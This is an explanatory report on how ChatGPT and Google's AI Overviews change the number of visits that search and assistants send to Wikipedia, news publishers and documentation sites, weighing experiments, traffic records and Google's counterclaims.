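The difference was similar within a single household. In an average week, the share for ChatGPT was 29 percentage points lower than for Google. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% never followed a recorded link from it in ten months, compared with 9.6% for Google. ChatGPT's share rose during the study, from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7%, as more people got access to web search.

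A session without a visit may mean the person got a good answer, or that they gave up. Many sessions probably had no links to click, because ChatGPT answered without searching or was helping with a task such as writing an email. The 5.4% is therefore a fair measure of how often ChatGPT sessions overall lead to site visits, but it understates how often people click when ChatGPT gives them links.

In a browser study by Gholami and colleagues, about 70% of messages to assistants were followed by an outside visit within five minutes, compared with about 64% of the same people's searches. This looks like the opposite result, but the study counted any visit to another site, including one to a page the person already had open or reached by typing its address. Someone who asked ChatGPT to shorten a paragraph and then returned to their document would count. Shi and colleagues counted only visits for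 which the browser recorded ChatGPT as the source.

The visits that ChatGPT did send went to a different mix of sites than Google's. The table shows each site group's share of ChatGPT's referrals minus its share of Google's.

| Kind of site | Difference in share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reference and knowledge | +13.1 |
| Online tools | +8.8 |
| Academic research | +5.4 |
| Software development | +4.7 |
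| Social media | −15.7 |
| All sites funded mainly by advertising | −27.5 |

The last row overlaps with the others because it groups sites by how they earn money. Wikipedia, for example, counts as both a reference site and a site funded by donations. A recipe site with advertisements might lose share in one grouping and gain it in the other.

A larger share does not necessarily mean more visits. In these data, Google sent 31.5 million recorded visits and ChatGPT sent 168,000. Even if all of ChatGPT's referrals had gone to reference sites, they would have equaled about half a percent of Google's total. An encyclopedia can therefore rank high among ChatGPT's destinations and still lose far more visitors from Google than it gains from ChatGPT.

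People browsing reference sites were also among the least likely to follow a link from ChatGPT. About 5.5% of ChatGPT sessions led to a referral when most of the surrounding browsing was on reference sites, compared with 13.6% when it was on sites for software developers. This may be because ChatGPT can give a fact such as the date of a treaty in its reply, while a programmer might still need to visit a site to download a package or read a long manual.

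### Adding up the visits

A site's visits from search engines and assistants are the sum of two parts:

visits = searches × click rate + sessions × referral rate

The click rate is the average number of visits per search, and the referral rate is the average number per assistant session. The sum of visits from searches and assistant sessions leaves out visits by people who type a site's address or use a bookmark. As the number of assistant sessions grows, they can reduce the number of searches (substitution) or increase it (complementarity).

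Google searches lead to a site 31.1% of the time, and ChatGPT sessions 5.4% of the time. If 100 questions moved from Google to ChatGPT, the number leading to a site would fall from about 31 to about 5, a drop of roughly 83%.

That calculation is misleading, first because it compares sessions with searches, and one ChatGPT session with follow-up questions may replace several Google searches. The gap is wider when sessions are compared with sessions. When people were mostly browsing reference sites, 68% of their Google sessions led to at least one outside visit, compared with the 5.5% for ChatGPT.

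The two percentages also count each search or session with a visit only once, whether it led to one visit or ten. Dividing all recorded visits by all searches or sessions gives 0.51 visits per Google search and 0.41 per ChatGPT session, a much smaller gap. A few people who followed many links probably raised the ChatGPT figure. It may also be too high because the visits could include some from chats without an account, most of which the session count missed. ChatGPT's true referral rate is probably between 0.054 and 0.41.

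Many chats, such as requests for a birthday poem, would never have been searches. The table shows how 100 ChatGPT sessions would affect visits, depending on how many Google searches they replaced.

| Google searches replaced by 100 ChatGPT sessions | Change, counting only whether there was a visit | Change, counting every recorded visit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −57 | −61 |
| 100 | −26 | −10 |
| 50 | −10 | +16 |
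| 10 | +2 | +36 |

Sites lose overall if 100 sessions replace more than about 17 searches by the first count, or more than about 81 by the second. None of the three studies measured how many searches the sessions replace, because none could match a conversation to the searches it replaced. Usage surveys suggest that about half of what people send ChatGPT asks for information or advice, but they can't show how many of the people asking would otherwise have searched.

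The table also assumes that people give up typical searches, which is probably wrong. Someone who searches for their bank will click the link and keep using Google for it, whereas someone who looks up a date may read it on the results page and leave. If people mostly give up searches of the second kind, sites lose fewer visits than the average click rate suggests. Padilla and colleagues found no detectable change in total visits from search engines, even though searches fell by 21.7%. But the margin of error was about 50% in either direction, so visits could also have fallen as much as searches. Visits to the least-visited sites, which made up a quarter of that traffic, fell by about 21%, though this too was only marginally significant.

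Some visits that an assistant causes will be counted as coming from Google. If a person learns the name of the Treaty of Nystad from ChatGPT, searches Google for it and opens Wikipedia, the visit counts as Google's. In Shi and colleagues' data, 79% of ChatGPT sessions had search engine activity within half an hour before or after. It is unknown how many of those searches the assistant prompted, since people search so often that many would fall within half an hour of anything else they did.

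Even so, links in ChatGPT are unlikely to make up for a fall in searching as large as the one after adoption. Shi and colleagues' adopters made 13.8 fewer searches a week from week 20, or about seven fewer visits at 0.51 visits per search. To replace those visits at 0.41 per session, a household would need 17 ChatGPT sessions a week. At the lower rates, it would need about 80 for the same loss of searches. The average household that used ChatGPT had about seven recorded sessions in ten months. Regular users will have had many more, but probably not 17 every week. If ChatGPT caused the whole fall, and the lost searches were as likely as others to end in a click, these households made fewer site visits through search engines and ChatGPT combined.

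## What an answer above the links does to clicks

People choose to take a question to ChatGPT, but those who stay with Google may get a generated answer anyway, either in an AI Overview above the links or in AI Mode, which replaces the results page with a conversation. Google made Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 and brought them to the European Union in early 2025.

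An Overview's effect on websites is easier to measure than ChatGPT's, because Google, rather than the user, decides when an Overview appears. A researcher can also remove the Overview from the page before the user sees it.

### Hiding the answer from some people

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) describe an experiment that did this with a Chrome extension. They recruited Americans through Prolific in January 2026 and accepted only people who searched mainly with Google, used only Chrome as their browser, and had browsed actively over the previous 20 days. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 took part. Agarwal and Sen excluded 19 people because they worked for Google's program for rating search results.

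The extension assigned each person at random to one of three groups for two weeks:

- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- 374 people saw Google without Overviews. Whenever Google sent one, the extension removed it and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode every time they searched.

For the second group, the extension also recorded which searches would have shown an Overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search with and without one. The table shows the results from their April 2026 draft. A click is a click on any unpaid link to an outside website, including links inside an Overview.

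| | Google as usual | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that triggered an Overview: clicks per 100 searches | 38 | 61 |
| Searches that triggered an Overview: share with no click | 72% | 54% |
| Other searches: clicks per 100 searches | 63 | 66 |
| Other searches: share with no click | 50% | 47% |

The small differences in the last two rows could easily be chance. That is reassuring, because the extension changed nothing on those pages.

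The paper's June revision changed the main results only slightly. Agarwal and Sen now estimate that an Overview reduces clicks to outside sites by 39.8% and increases searches without any such click by 34.5%. In the revised data, 100 searches with an Overview led to 37 clicks, compared with 62 when the extension hid it. Clicks on advertisements did not change noticeably, though they were so few that the experiment could have missed a small effect.

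More than 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change to Google or weren't sure whether there had been one, so they are unlikely to have clicked more to please the researchers. In Seufert's podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen says about 60% of participants kept the extension after the two weeks. The researchers then swapped the two main groups. People who got Overviews back clicked less and people who lost them clicked more, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*. The first result therefore can't have come just from one group being more inclined to click.

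The experiment included only fairly active searchers on desktop computers. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, expects a larger effect on phones, which is plausible because an Overview fills more of a small screen.

### Which links lose the clicks

More than 87% of the Overviews appeared at the top of the page, and these accounted for nearly all of the effect. In the April draft, searches with an Overview at the top led to 32 clicks per 100 searches, and hiding the Overview raised this to 60. When the Overview appeared further down, hiding it made almost no difference (68 and 69 clicks per 100 searches).

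Agarwal and Sen point out that someone would have to vary the position of Overviews at random to find out whether moving them all down the page would restore the lost clicks. Google now chooses the position, and it may put an Overview lower when it expects people to want the links.

The highest-ranked ordinary results lost the most clicks. The first result received 12 clicks per 100 searches with an Overview above it and 23 without one. The second received 4 with an Overview and 9 without. Ahrefs, which compared click rates across keywords, had estimated a loss of 34.5% for top-ranked pages in April 2025 and 58% in February 2026. The experiment's figure for the first result, about 48%, falls between the two.

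The links inside an Overview replace few of the lost clicks. They received about 7% or 8% of the clicks, or roughly 3 of the 37 clicks per 100 searches in the revised data. Clicks on the other links therefore fell from 62 to about 34 per 100 searches. EMARKETER's *Google's 5 AI search updates aim to curb zero-click losses* reports that Google has since made the links in Overviews and AI Mode more prominent. The effect of such changes was still unknown when Seufert interviewed Agarwal.

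Informational searches, in which someone wants to learn something, matter most to knowledge sites. They made up 71% of searches in the revised data, and Google showed Overviews on 53% of them, compared with 15% of navigational searches and 6% of transactional ones. More than nine in ten Overviews therefore appeared on informational searches. Hiding Overviews raised clicks on these searches by 26 per 100. PPC Land reports no clear change for the other two kinds, but the experiment included far fewer of them.

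Overviews reduced clicks to sites by about 32 per 100 searches among people over 37 and by about 18 among younger people. The effect was also larger among people who were comfortable with AI tools, perhaps because they were more willing to accept the answer without opening a page.

### From some searches to all of them

The 39.8% fall applies only to searches that show an Overview. To estimate the effect on all searches, the others have to be included. In the April draft, Google showed Overviews on 43% of searches in the group that used Google as usual. Assuming that the other searches led to 63 clicks per 100 either way, the averages are:

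- with Overviews: 0.43 × 38 + 0.57 × 63 = about 52 clicks per 100 searches
- without Overviews: 0.43 × 61 + 0.57 × 63 = about 62 clicks per 100 searches

Overviews therefore reduce clicks across all searches by about 16%. Comparing the two groups' overall averages gives a fall from 64 to 52, or 19%. But that comparison includes the small difference on searches where the extension did nothing, so 16% is probably the better estimate.

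This meant that a typical participant made seven or eight fewer visits to websites over two weeks. People who saw Google as usual made about 98 searches in that time and clicked through to outside sites about 51 times.

The average drop in clicks depends heavily on how often Google shows an Overview. SparkToro's figure was only about 16% of results pages, and at that rate the same effect per search would reduce all clicks by about 6%. Aral, Li and Zuo found Overviews on 67% of a set of queries they had put together themselves. If ordinary searches reached that level, the same effect per search would reduce all clicks by about 25%.

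Overviews also account for only some zero-click searches, in which the person opens no outside site. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that as many as 68% of American Google searches ended this way in early 2026. In the experiment, 60% of searches ended without a click when people saw Google as usual, and 50% did when the extension hid every Overview. Searches also end without a click when people rephrase their queries, find a sports score on the results page or give up, as they did before Google added generated answers.

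### What people thought of the change

At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Both main groups gave average ratings of about 4 out of 5 on all three. People who had gone two weeks without Overviews were no less satisfied than people who had seen them on two-fifths of their searches.

The claim in Radsch's headline that Overviews "give users nothing" goes too far. Someone who learns the name of a treaty ten seconds sooner has gained something, but probably won't remember the time saved when surveyed two weeks later. Agarwal makes much the same point to Seufert and suggests that people read an Overview when it is in front of them and are equally happy with the links when it isn't. The survey makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one could still add up to a lot over billions of searches.

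People in the AI Mode group gave much lower ratings than people who saw Google as usual. PPC Land reports differences of 1.14 points for satisfaction, 1.15 for quality and 0.87 for ease. Many more of them also left the experiment, some by uninstalling the extension and others by installing a different one that makes Google show plain links. Those who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, so the ratings probably understate how much the whole group disliked it.

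AI Mode led to even fewer website visits. The people who stayed in that group made 36 clicks per 100 searches, compared with 52 in the group that saw Google as usual. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, so 36 may be too high to compare fairly with ordinary searches. They treat these results as exploratory because so many people dropped out.

The low ratings may also be a poor guide to how people rate AI Mode when they use it by choice. People can normally choose it for questions that suit it, but the extension sent participants there even when they just wanted their bank's website. Still, now that Google has combined Overviews and AI Mode, clicks per conversation may come to matter more than clicks per results page.

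### English Wikipedia after the American launch

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured what happened to Wikipedia's traffic when Google launched Overviews. Wikipedia publishes monthly counts of each article's visits from search engines, but not the readers' countries, so the researchers used language as a rough guide to location. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. Most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe, where Google did not make Overviews standard until 2025.

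Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan matched about 500,000 English articles with their German versions and about 531,000 with their French ones. They compared the editions before and after May 2024 using difference-in-differences, which the studies of ChatGPT adopters also used. The table shows the average monthly visits per article from search engines.

| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
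|---|---|---|---|
| English, articles matched with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, articles matched with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Search visits fell in all three languages, including the two whose readers mostly had no Overviews. If the English articles had followed the same trend as the German ones, they would have averaged about 3,764 visits a month. They averaged 3,559, or 5.45% fewer. The same calculation with the French articles gives 4.82%. Comparing only English Wikipedia's visits before and after the launch could have made the loss from Overviews look three times as large.

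The researchers estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month. Given the margin of error, the fall could be about 3% to 8% in the German comparison and about 2% to 7% in the French one.

These margins depend on the parallel trends assumption, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested how much the trends could diverge before the result became uncertain. The estimated fall remains distinguishable from zero if the trends drifted apart each month by up to 40% (German) or 35% (French) of the largest monthly drift before the launch. They call this considerable robustness because the drift could add up over eight months. But a monthly drift half as large as the largest one before the launch would put the result in doubt.

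Other comparisons suggest a larger fall. English articles had been gaining on French ones before May 2024. Assuming that trend would have continued without Overviews, the loss was about 11%, more than twice the main French estimate. A comparison with Japanese articles gives 16.5%, but that comparison covers only the period to July 2024, before Google launched Overviews in Japan, and the Japanese edition's readers differ more from the English edition's. Overviews very probably reduced Wikipedia's search visits, but the size of the loss is much less certain.

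The estimates also cover only visits that come straight from a search engine. A person who opens the article on the Treaty of Nystad might go on to read about Livonia and Peter the Great. If an Overview answers their question, Wikipedia loses those page views too. About 40% of Wikipedia's traffic comes from people moving from one article to another, but the public data don't show how many of them first arrived from a search.

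### How 5% and 40% can both be right

The experiment's 39.8% is the effect on searches that show an Overview, while Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's estimate of about 5% is for all search visits to English Wikipedia, including many from countries without Overviews or from searches that didn't trigger one.

If the entire 5.45% fall took place among the 40% of traffic that came from the United States, American search visits would have fallen by about 14% (5.45 ÷ 0.40). This is close to the experiment's average of 16% across all searches.

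The 14% is only an illustration, and the close match is partly luck. Google brought Overviews to Japan in August 2024 and to many other countries later, so some of the loss may have come from outside the United States. The American share is also based on all of Wikipedia's traffic, and may be different for search visits. The two studies were more than a year apart, and Google kept changing which searches got an Overview.

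The calculation is uncertain because it depends on how many searches showed an Overview. If 41% of those American visits would have come from searches with an Overview, as in the experiment, visits from those searches would have fallen by about 33%. But Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite outside estimates from 2025 that put Overviews on only about 18% of Google searches. At that rate, the fall would have to be about 76%, which is hard to believe. Either Overviews were much more common on searches that lead to Wikipedia, which is likely, or something else caused part of the loss.

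Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan offer further reasons for the gap between the two results. Wikipedia may lose less than other publishers, and the people who volunteered for the experiment may have been unusually active and knowledgeable. Wikipedia is also among the sites that AI summaries cite most often, but it still lost visits, so the links in Overviews evidently did not make up for the visits lost to the answers above the ordinary results.

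### Pew's browsing records

The Pew Research Center published the best-known comparison of this kind in 2025, before the experiment, using browsing records from nearly 900 American adults. Tech-Now's *Google AI Overviews Slash Click-Through Rates Almost in Half* reports that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary only 1% of the time. TechWyse's *Google Claims AI Search Features Send Billions of Weekly Clicks* reports that they ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

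Pew did not control who saw a summary. Google shows summaries mostly for informational searches, and someone looking for a single date might not have clicked a link even without one. Google rejected the study, citing "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

The experiment suggests that this problem was small, at least in early 2026. Among people who saw Google as usual, searches with an Overview led to 38 clicks per 100, compared with 63 for searches without one. A comparison like Pew's would therefore have found a fall of 40%, close to the 38% that Agarwal and Sen found in the same draft by hiding Overviews. Without Overviews, the searches that triggered them would have led to nearly as many clicks as the others.

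This makes Pew's result more believable but doesn't confirm its exact size. Pew's click rate fell by almost half, but the mix of searches with summaries may have differed a year earlier. With an Overview, 27% of searches in the experiment led to an outside site, compared with Pew's 8% for ordinary results. The two studies may have counted searches differently, so only the proportional falls are worth comparing.

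### Google's account

Google disagrees with most of this. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, its head of search, Liz Reid (2025), says that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" over the previous year, that the clicks had become more valuable and that people were searching more. Reid accepts that someone who asks when the next full moon is may not click. But she says that outside reports of steep falls often rely on flawed methods, isolated examples or losses that predate Google's AI features. Google did not publish the data behind these claims.

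Stable total clicks are compatible with the experiment. If Overviews reduce clicks per search by 16%, total clicks stay level when the number of searches grows by about 19%. That growth makes up for the loss only if Overviews caused it. If people would have searched more anyway, websites would be worse off, because the extra searches would have brought them more visits without Overviews.

The experiment found no clear sign that Overviews made people search more. Over two weeks, people with Overviews made about five more searches than people without them, but the margin of error ran from 12 fewer to 22 more. On searches that triggered an Overview, people made fewer clicks in total, even counting any extra searches. Two weeks may be too short to test Google's claim, though, because someone who has learned over a year that Google can answer long questions probably won't stop asking them as soon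 as the Overviews disappear.

The evidence on click quality is more direct. Reid defines a quality click as one where the person doesn't quickly go back. If Overviews mostly prevented poor clicks, the extra clicks people made without them should have been worse than the rest. Search Engine Journal reports that about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, whether or not the extension hid the Overviews. In both groups, about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without the person doing anything on the page, and people spent a similar amount of time on the site.

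Hiding Overviews raised the number of clicks from 37 to 62. If all 25 extra clicks had led to visits of under ten seconds, the share of these short visits would have risen from 18% to about half. The measures are crude, since a person can spend a minute on a page without finding anything useful. They also don't rule out Reid's claim that clicks improved from one year to the next, because that could have happened for other reasons. But they make it unlikely that Overviews mainly remove visits of little value to sites.

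Reid also says that traffic is moving between sites, with forums, videos and podcasts gaining while others lose. This could well be true. An encyclopedia, or any other site that answers plain factual questions, could lose many visits while the total number of clicks from Google stays the same.

In July 2026 another Google executive, Nick Fox, said that AI features in search send billions of clicks to websites every week. *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* (Southern, 2026) notes that outsiders cannot check this. The claim is roughly in line with the experiment. If 41% of Google's 13.7 billion daily searches showed an Overview and 3 in 100 of those led to a click on one of its links, Overviews would send sites about 1.2 billion clicks a week. At the experiment's rates, sites would still lose a net 10 billion or so clicks a week because of Overviews. Both estimates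 are very rough because they apply results from American desktop users to the whole world.

Site owners can now see some of these clicks in Google's Search Console, a free tool. It gained reports on AI features in June 2026, but Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) lists only how often a site's pages appeared, not clicks. Google added clicks at the start of December. It says that half of the sites that appear in its AI features every day have a higher click rate there than in search overall. The other half do not, and the claim counts a tiny site as much as a national newspaper.

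Early checks by outsiders are less favorable. Most of the websites that Wilson-Beales (2026) examined in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* had a lower click rate in the AI features. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reports that the combined rate across ten sites was less than half the rate for web search. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, reports mixed results from other site owners. These sites are not a representative sample of the web.

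Even complete figures from Search Console would not show how many visits Overviews prevent. A site could have a high click rate on its link in an Overview and still lose more visits from its ordinary link underneath. Google could measure the loss by hiding Overviews from a random group of users, and Agarwal tells Seufert that the company must already have run such a test.

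## What the traffic records of knowledge sites show

Since 2025, most published traffic records have shown fewer people arriving from Google. These records can establish that traffic fell, but not that assistants caused the fall, because they don't include what the missing readers did instead. Site owners can't run an experiment to find the cause either, because they can't hide Google's AI Overviews from a random half of their readers.

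Figures for the whole web have the same problem. Rijo (2026), in *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users*, reports SparkToro's estimate that visits to the million most popular websites fell by 12.2% between 2022 and the third quarter of 2026. Over the same period the number of people online grew by 24%, so visits per person fell by 29.2%. AI answers may well be part of the reason, but people also now use apps for many things they once did on websites, and the pandemic may have made 2022 an unusually busy baseline. The 29.2% also depends on an estimate of how many people are online, so revising that estimate would change the figure even if nobody's habits changed.

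### What else can lower the count

Apart from AI, at least five things can reduce the traffic that a knowledge site records:

- People watch videos when they would once have read. Someone curious about the Great Northern War may find ten minutes on YouTube or TikTok and never want the article.
- Google changes its ranking. A site that drops from second place to twelfth can lose most of its search visitors to the sites that moved up.
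- The news gets quieter. An election or a war brings readers to news sites and encyclopedias, and the following year looks bad by comparison.
- The site gets better at detecting bots. Page views that it used to credit to people disappear from the count, although no person has left.
- The decline began earlier. If readers were already leaving in 2019, ChatGPT may have sped up the decline but can't have started it.

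Even when AI reduces a site's traffic, the reduction may come from AI Overviews in search results rather than from chat assistants, and the site's own records can't show which.

### Wikipedia

Around May 2025, Wikipedia's traffic was unusually high, and the extra visitors looked human. The Wikimedia Foundation investigated and found bots designed to evade detection. After updating its filter and reclassifying the traffic from March to August, the foundation announced in October that human page views were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* reports that Marshall Miller, a senior product director at the foundation, linked the decline to AI search and social platforms.

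The new filter may have exaggerated the fall, because the foundation reportedly applied it only to 2025. If bots had made 3 of every 100 page views that the foundation counted as human in 2024, the real human total would have fallen from 97 to 92, or about 5%.

That explanation is weaker for the latest figures. Open Future's *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026), a white paper from a European think tank, reports that human page views fell by an average of 8% in 2025 and 11.7% in the first five months of 2026. In May 2026 people viewed 12.4 billion pages, the lowest monthly figure since the current records began in 2015. The foundation had already reclassified traffic from March to May 2025, so the 2026 comparison uses the new filter for most of the months in both years.

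Most of the lost readers seem to have come from search engines, but the published figures are hard to reconcile. Open Future reports that search's share of Wikipedia's human traffic fell from 48% in 2022 to 36% in 2025, and that a 22% fall in visits from Google explains virtually all of the decline in total traffic. If 48 of every 100 views came from search in 2022, a 22% fall would leave about 37. Those 37 would be 36% of the new total only if total views had risen to about 104. The percentages probably cover different months, languages or search engines.

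The Wikimedia Foundation gives a much higher share in its draft plan for 2026–27, reporting that nearly 90% of visitors have historically arrived through Google. The Foundation may be counting people, while the other figure counts page views. Someone who arrives from Google and reads three articles is one visitor from Google, but only one of the three page views came from a search.

The missing readers used to come through Google, but that doesn't explain why they stopped. AI Overviews account for some of the loss. They are estimated to have cut English Wikipedia's search visits by about 5% in 2024. If search supplies between a third and a half of the site's page views, that cut would be roughly 2% of the total. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure.

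The foundation doesn't seem to expect a recovery soon. Its goal is to keep the drop in page views from Google under 10% by the end of December, according to Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost (2026).

Some Wikipedians think the decline has older causes. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, argues that AI sped up the decline but did not start it. Henner gives more weight to younger people scrolling through fragments instead of reading articles, and points out that page views across Wikimedia's projects fell from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, while the number of internet users grew by 83%.

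Those totals are weak evidence for an early decline. If page views fell by 8% in 2025, they would have been about 192 billion in 2024, almost the same as in 2016. This comparison is rough because the 8% is for Wikipedia alone. Henner also suspects that undetected bots have inflated the totals. If the number of these bots grew every year, they could have hidden an earlier loss of human readers.

*Wikipedia's traffic drop* (Villa, 2026) gives better evidence because it follows the same articles over time. Villa sampled 5,000 articles from a list of important topics that editors maintain, and compared their page views in 2016–2019 with those in the year to March 2026. Across eight languages, views fell by 26%.

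The fall varied widely by subject. Articles on mathematics, the physical sciences and technology lost between 43% and 85% of their views, whereas biographies and geography articles lost less than 10% in half of the languages. Students asking ChatGPT to explain their homework could produce roughly this pattern, but so could a move to explanatory videos.

Chat assistants explain the differences between languages less well. English speakers use assistants heavily, and companies test their best models in English, yet views of English Wikipedia fell the least, by about 15%. Views of the Spanish and Portuguese editions fell the most, to more than 50% below their level in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out. Villa thinks language models are probably the largest cause but also names social media, apps and Google's ranking.

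Some Spanish-speaking editors suspect that Google ranks their articles lower because they are out of date. In English, the most recently edited tenth of the articles lost about 7% of their views, and the least recently edited tenth lost 34%. But in Japanese the gap was only one percentage point, so a lack of recent edits can't be the main reason for the losses everywhere.

### News and magazine publishers

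Most traffic figures for publishers come from Chartbeat, which sells them measurement software. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that, in Chartbeat's data, Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% from July 2025 to July 2026, twice as steeply as the year before. If the earlier fall was about 20%, these publishers lost roughly half of their visits from Google Search in two years.

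Individual companies report similar losses. Southern (2026), in *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*, reported in November that visits from Google's unpaid results to Ziff Davis, the American publisher of PCMag, fell by about 37%. One company's figure can partly reflect how Google ranks its sites. Figures covering hundreds of publishers are less affected by this because some publishers should gain when others drop, though a ranking change that favored forums or videos could still hurt nearly all of them.

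The table sets these figures beside two others from Chartbeat and one from the news site Axios.

| What was counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search referrals, over 2,500 publisher sites (Chartbeat) | November 2024 to November 2025 | −33% |
| Google Search referrals, hundreds of publishers (Chartbeat) | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |
| Unpaid Google referrals, Ziff Davis | Reported November 2026 | about −37% |
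| American visits to top news sites (Axios) | November 2024 to August 2026 | −30% |
| All page views, publishers using Chartbeat | 2024 to 2025, weekly averages | −6% |

Two of the rows start in November 2024, when the United States elected a president. Flynn and Fischer (2026) report in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* that visits to top news sites peaked at about 68 million that month and fell to 47.6 million in August 2026. Visits would be lower in an August than in an election month even if nobody had changed their reading habits.

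The election probably exaggerates the 33% fall as well. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google Search referrals in the same data were down only 21% since May 2023, so they must have been about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023. The 40% fall doesn't have this problem, because neither July had an American presidential election. July 2026 had the closing weeks of a football World Cup, which should have increased interest in the news.

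Overviews alone can't easily explain a 40% fall in one year. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, they cut clicks by about 40% on the searches that showed them. For Overviews to cut all visits from Google by that much, Google would have had to go from showing none to showing them on every search within that year, and it had been showing them to Americans since May 2024. Overviews may take more clicks from news sites or on phones than they did in the experiment, and some people had switched to AI Mode or ChatGPT. But other causes, such as changes in how Google ranks and displays news, probably contributed.

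Rijo (2026), in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*, reports that search engines' share of publishers' page views fell over the year in nine of Chartbeat's ten regions. In Africa it rose from 41% to 46%. In North America the share was 21%, 20% and 21% in the first three quarters of 2025, then 16%, 13%, 13% and 12% in the next four. The sharp drop at the end of 2025 came about a year and a half after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, so the launch itself can't explain it. Google may have started showing Overviews on more searches.

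*Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026) points out that a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer visits. But Chartbeat says total traffic across its network held steady. If that was also true in North America, the drop in search's share from 21% to 12% means about 43% fewer page views from search.

A broad definition of search can also hide a decline in ordinary web search. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search* reports that search, including Google Discover, supplied 19% of traffic at 565 American and British news publishers in July 2025, little changed since 2019. Discover, a feed of articles that Google shows on phones without anyone searching, had grown while ordinary search shrank. PPC Land's *Small publishers lost 60% of search traffic as AI reshapes the web* reports that web search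 fell from 51% of news publishers' referrals in 2023 to 27% by the end of 2025. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Discover is now declining as well, and faster than before, while direct traffic has grown.

Publishers' total traffic has held up much better than their search traffic. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports average weekly page views of 7.64 billion in 2024 and 7.19 billion in 2025. The company calls this 6% fall normal after a year with so many elections, but the loss of search visits could also explain the whole fall. If a fifth of page views came from search and a third of those disappeared, the total would fall by about 7%.

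Chartbeat also says that other sources are making up for the loss. Internal traffic, where a reader moves from one page of a site to another, rose from about 38% to 41% of page views at news and media sites. But a reader has to arrive before they can open a second page, so internal traffic can't replace arrivals indefinitely. Chartbeat sells tools for keeping readers on a site, so it has a reason to recommend this remedy.

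Small publishers have lost far more than large ones. Chartbeat's figures for the fall in search traffic are:

| Daily page views | Fall in search traffic |
|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 47% |
| More than 100,000 | 22% |

Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) describes these as losses over two years, but Chartbeat's chart labels them year over year. If Axios is right, the small sites lost about 37% a year. Chartbeat says large publishers lost less because readers know them by name and go to them directly. That would explain smaller losses in total traffic, but it is less clear why it would protect search traffic, unless many people search for the publisher's name.

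How Chartbeat sorted the sites could also exaggerate the difference. If it used recent traffic, a site that fell from 12,000 daily page views to 6,000 would count as small and make small sites look worse. A large site whose traffic collapsed would likewise leave the large group.

Forecasts are gloomier, though they mostly extend the same trends. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) describes a study of eight British publishers by the Association of Online Publishers, a trade body with an interest in drawing attention to publishers' losses. The association forecasts that the eight publishers' Google traffic will halve by the third quarter of 2027. The University of Oxford reports that 280 media leaders surveyed by its Reuters Institute feared a further 43% fall in search referrals over three years.

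### Documentation, homework help and health advice

Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages, is the best-known case among documentation sites. Its company earns money by selling ready-made page components, which developers mostly discover while reading the documentation. In January 2026, Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, wrote on GitHub that traffic to the documentation was down about 40% from early 2023, even though Tailwind was more popular than ever. Revenue had fallen by nearly 80%, and the company had just laid off three-quarters of its engineering team.

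People apparently hadn't lost interest in Tailwind, though a fall in visits alone usually can't rule that out. Coding assistants were trained on a lot of Tailwind code and can write more without a reference, so a developer may never need to look up the name of a style. This explanation also fits the donated chat histories, in which programming was among the topics that led to the fewest web searches.

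Other explanations are possible. Developers who have used Tailwind for years need the documentation less. Downloads, a common measure of a toolkit's popularity, include those by automated build systems and coding agents, so they can rise without any new human users. Revenue also fell much more than visits did, which suggests that something else hurt sales, perhaps free alternatives to the paid components or assistants that can build similar components on request.

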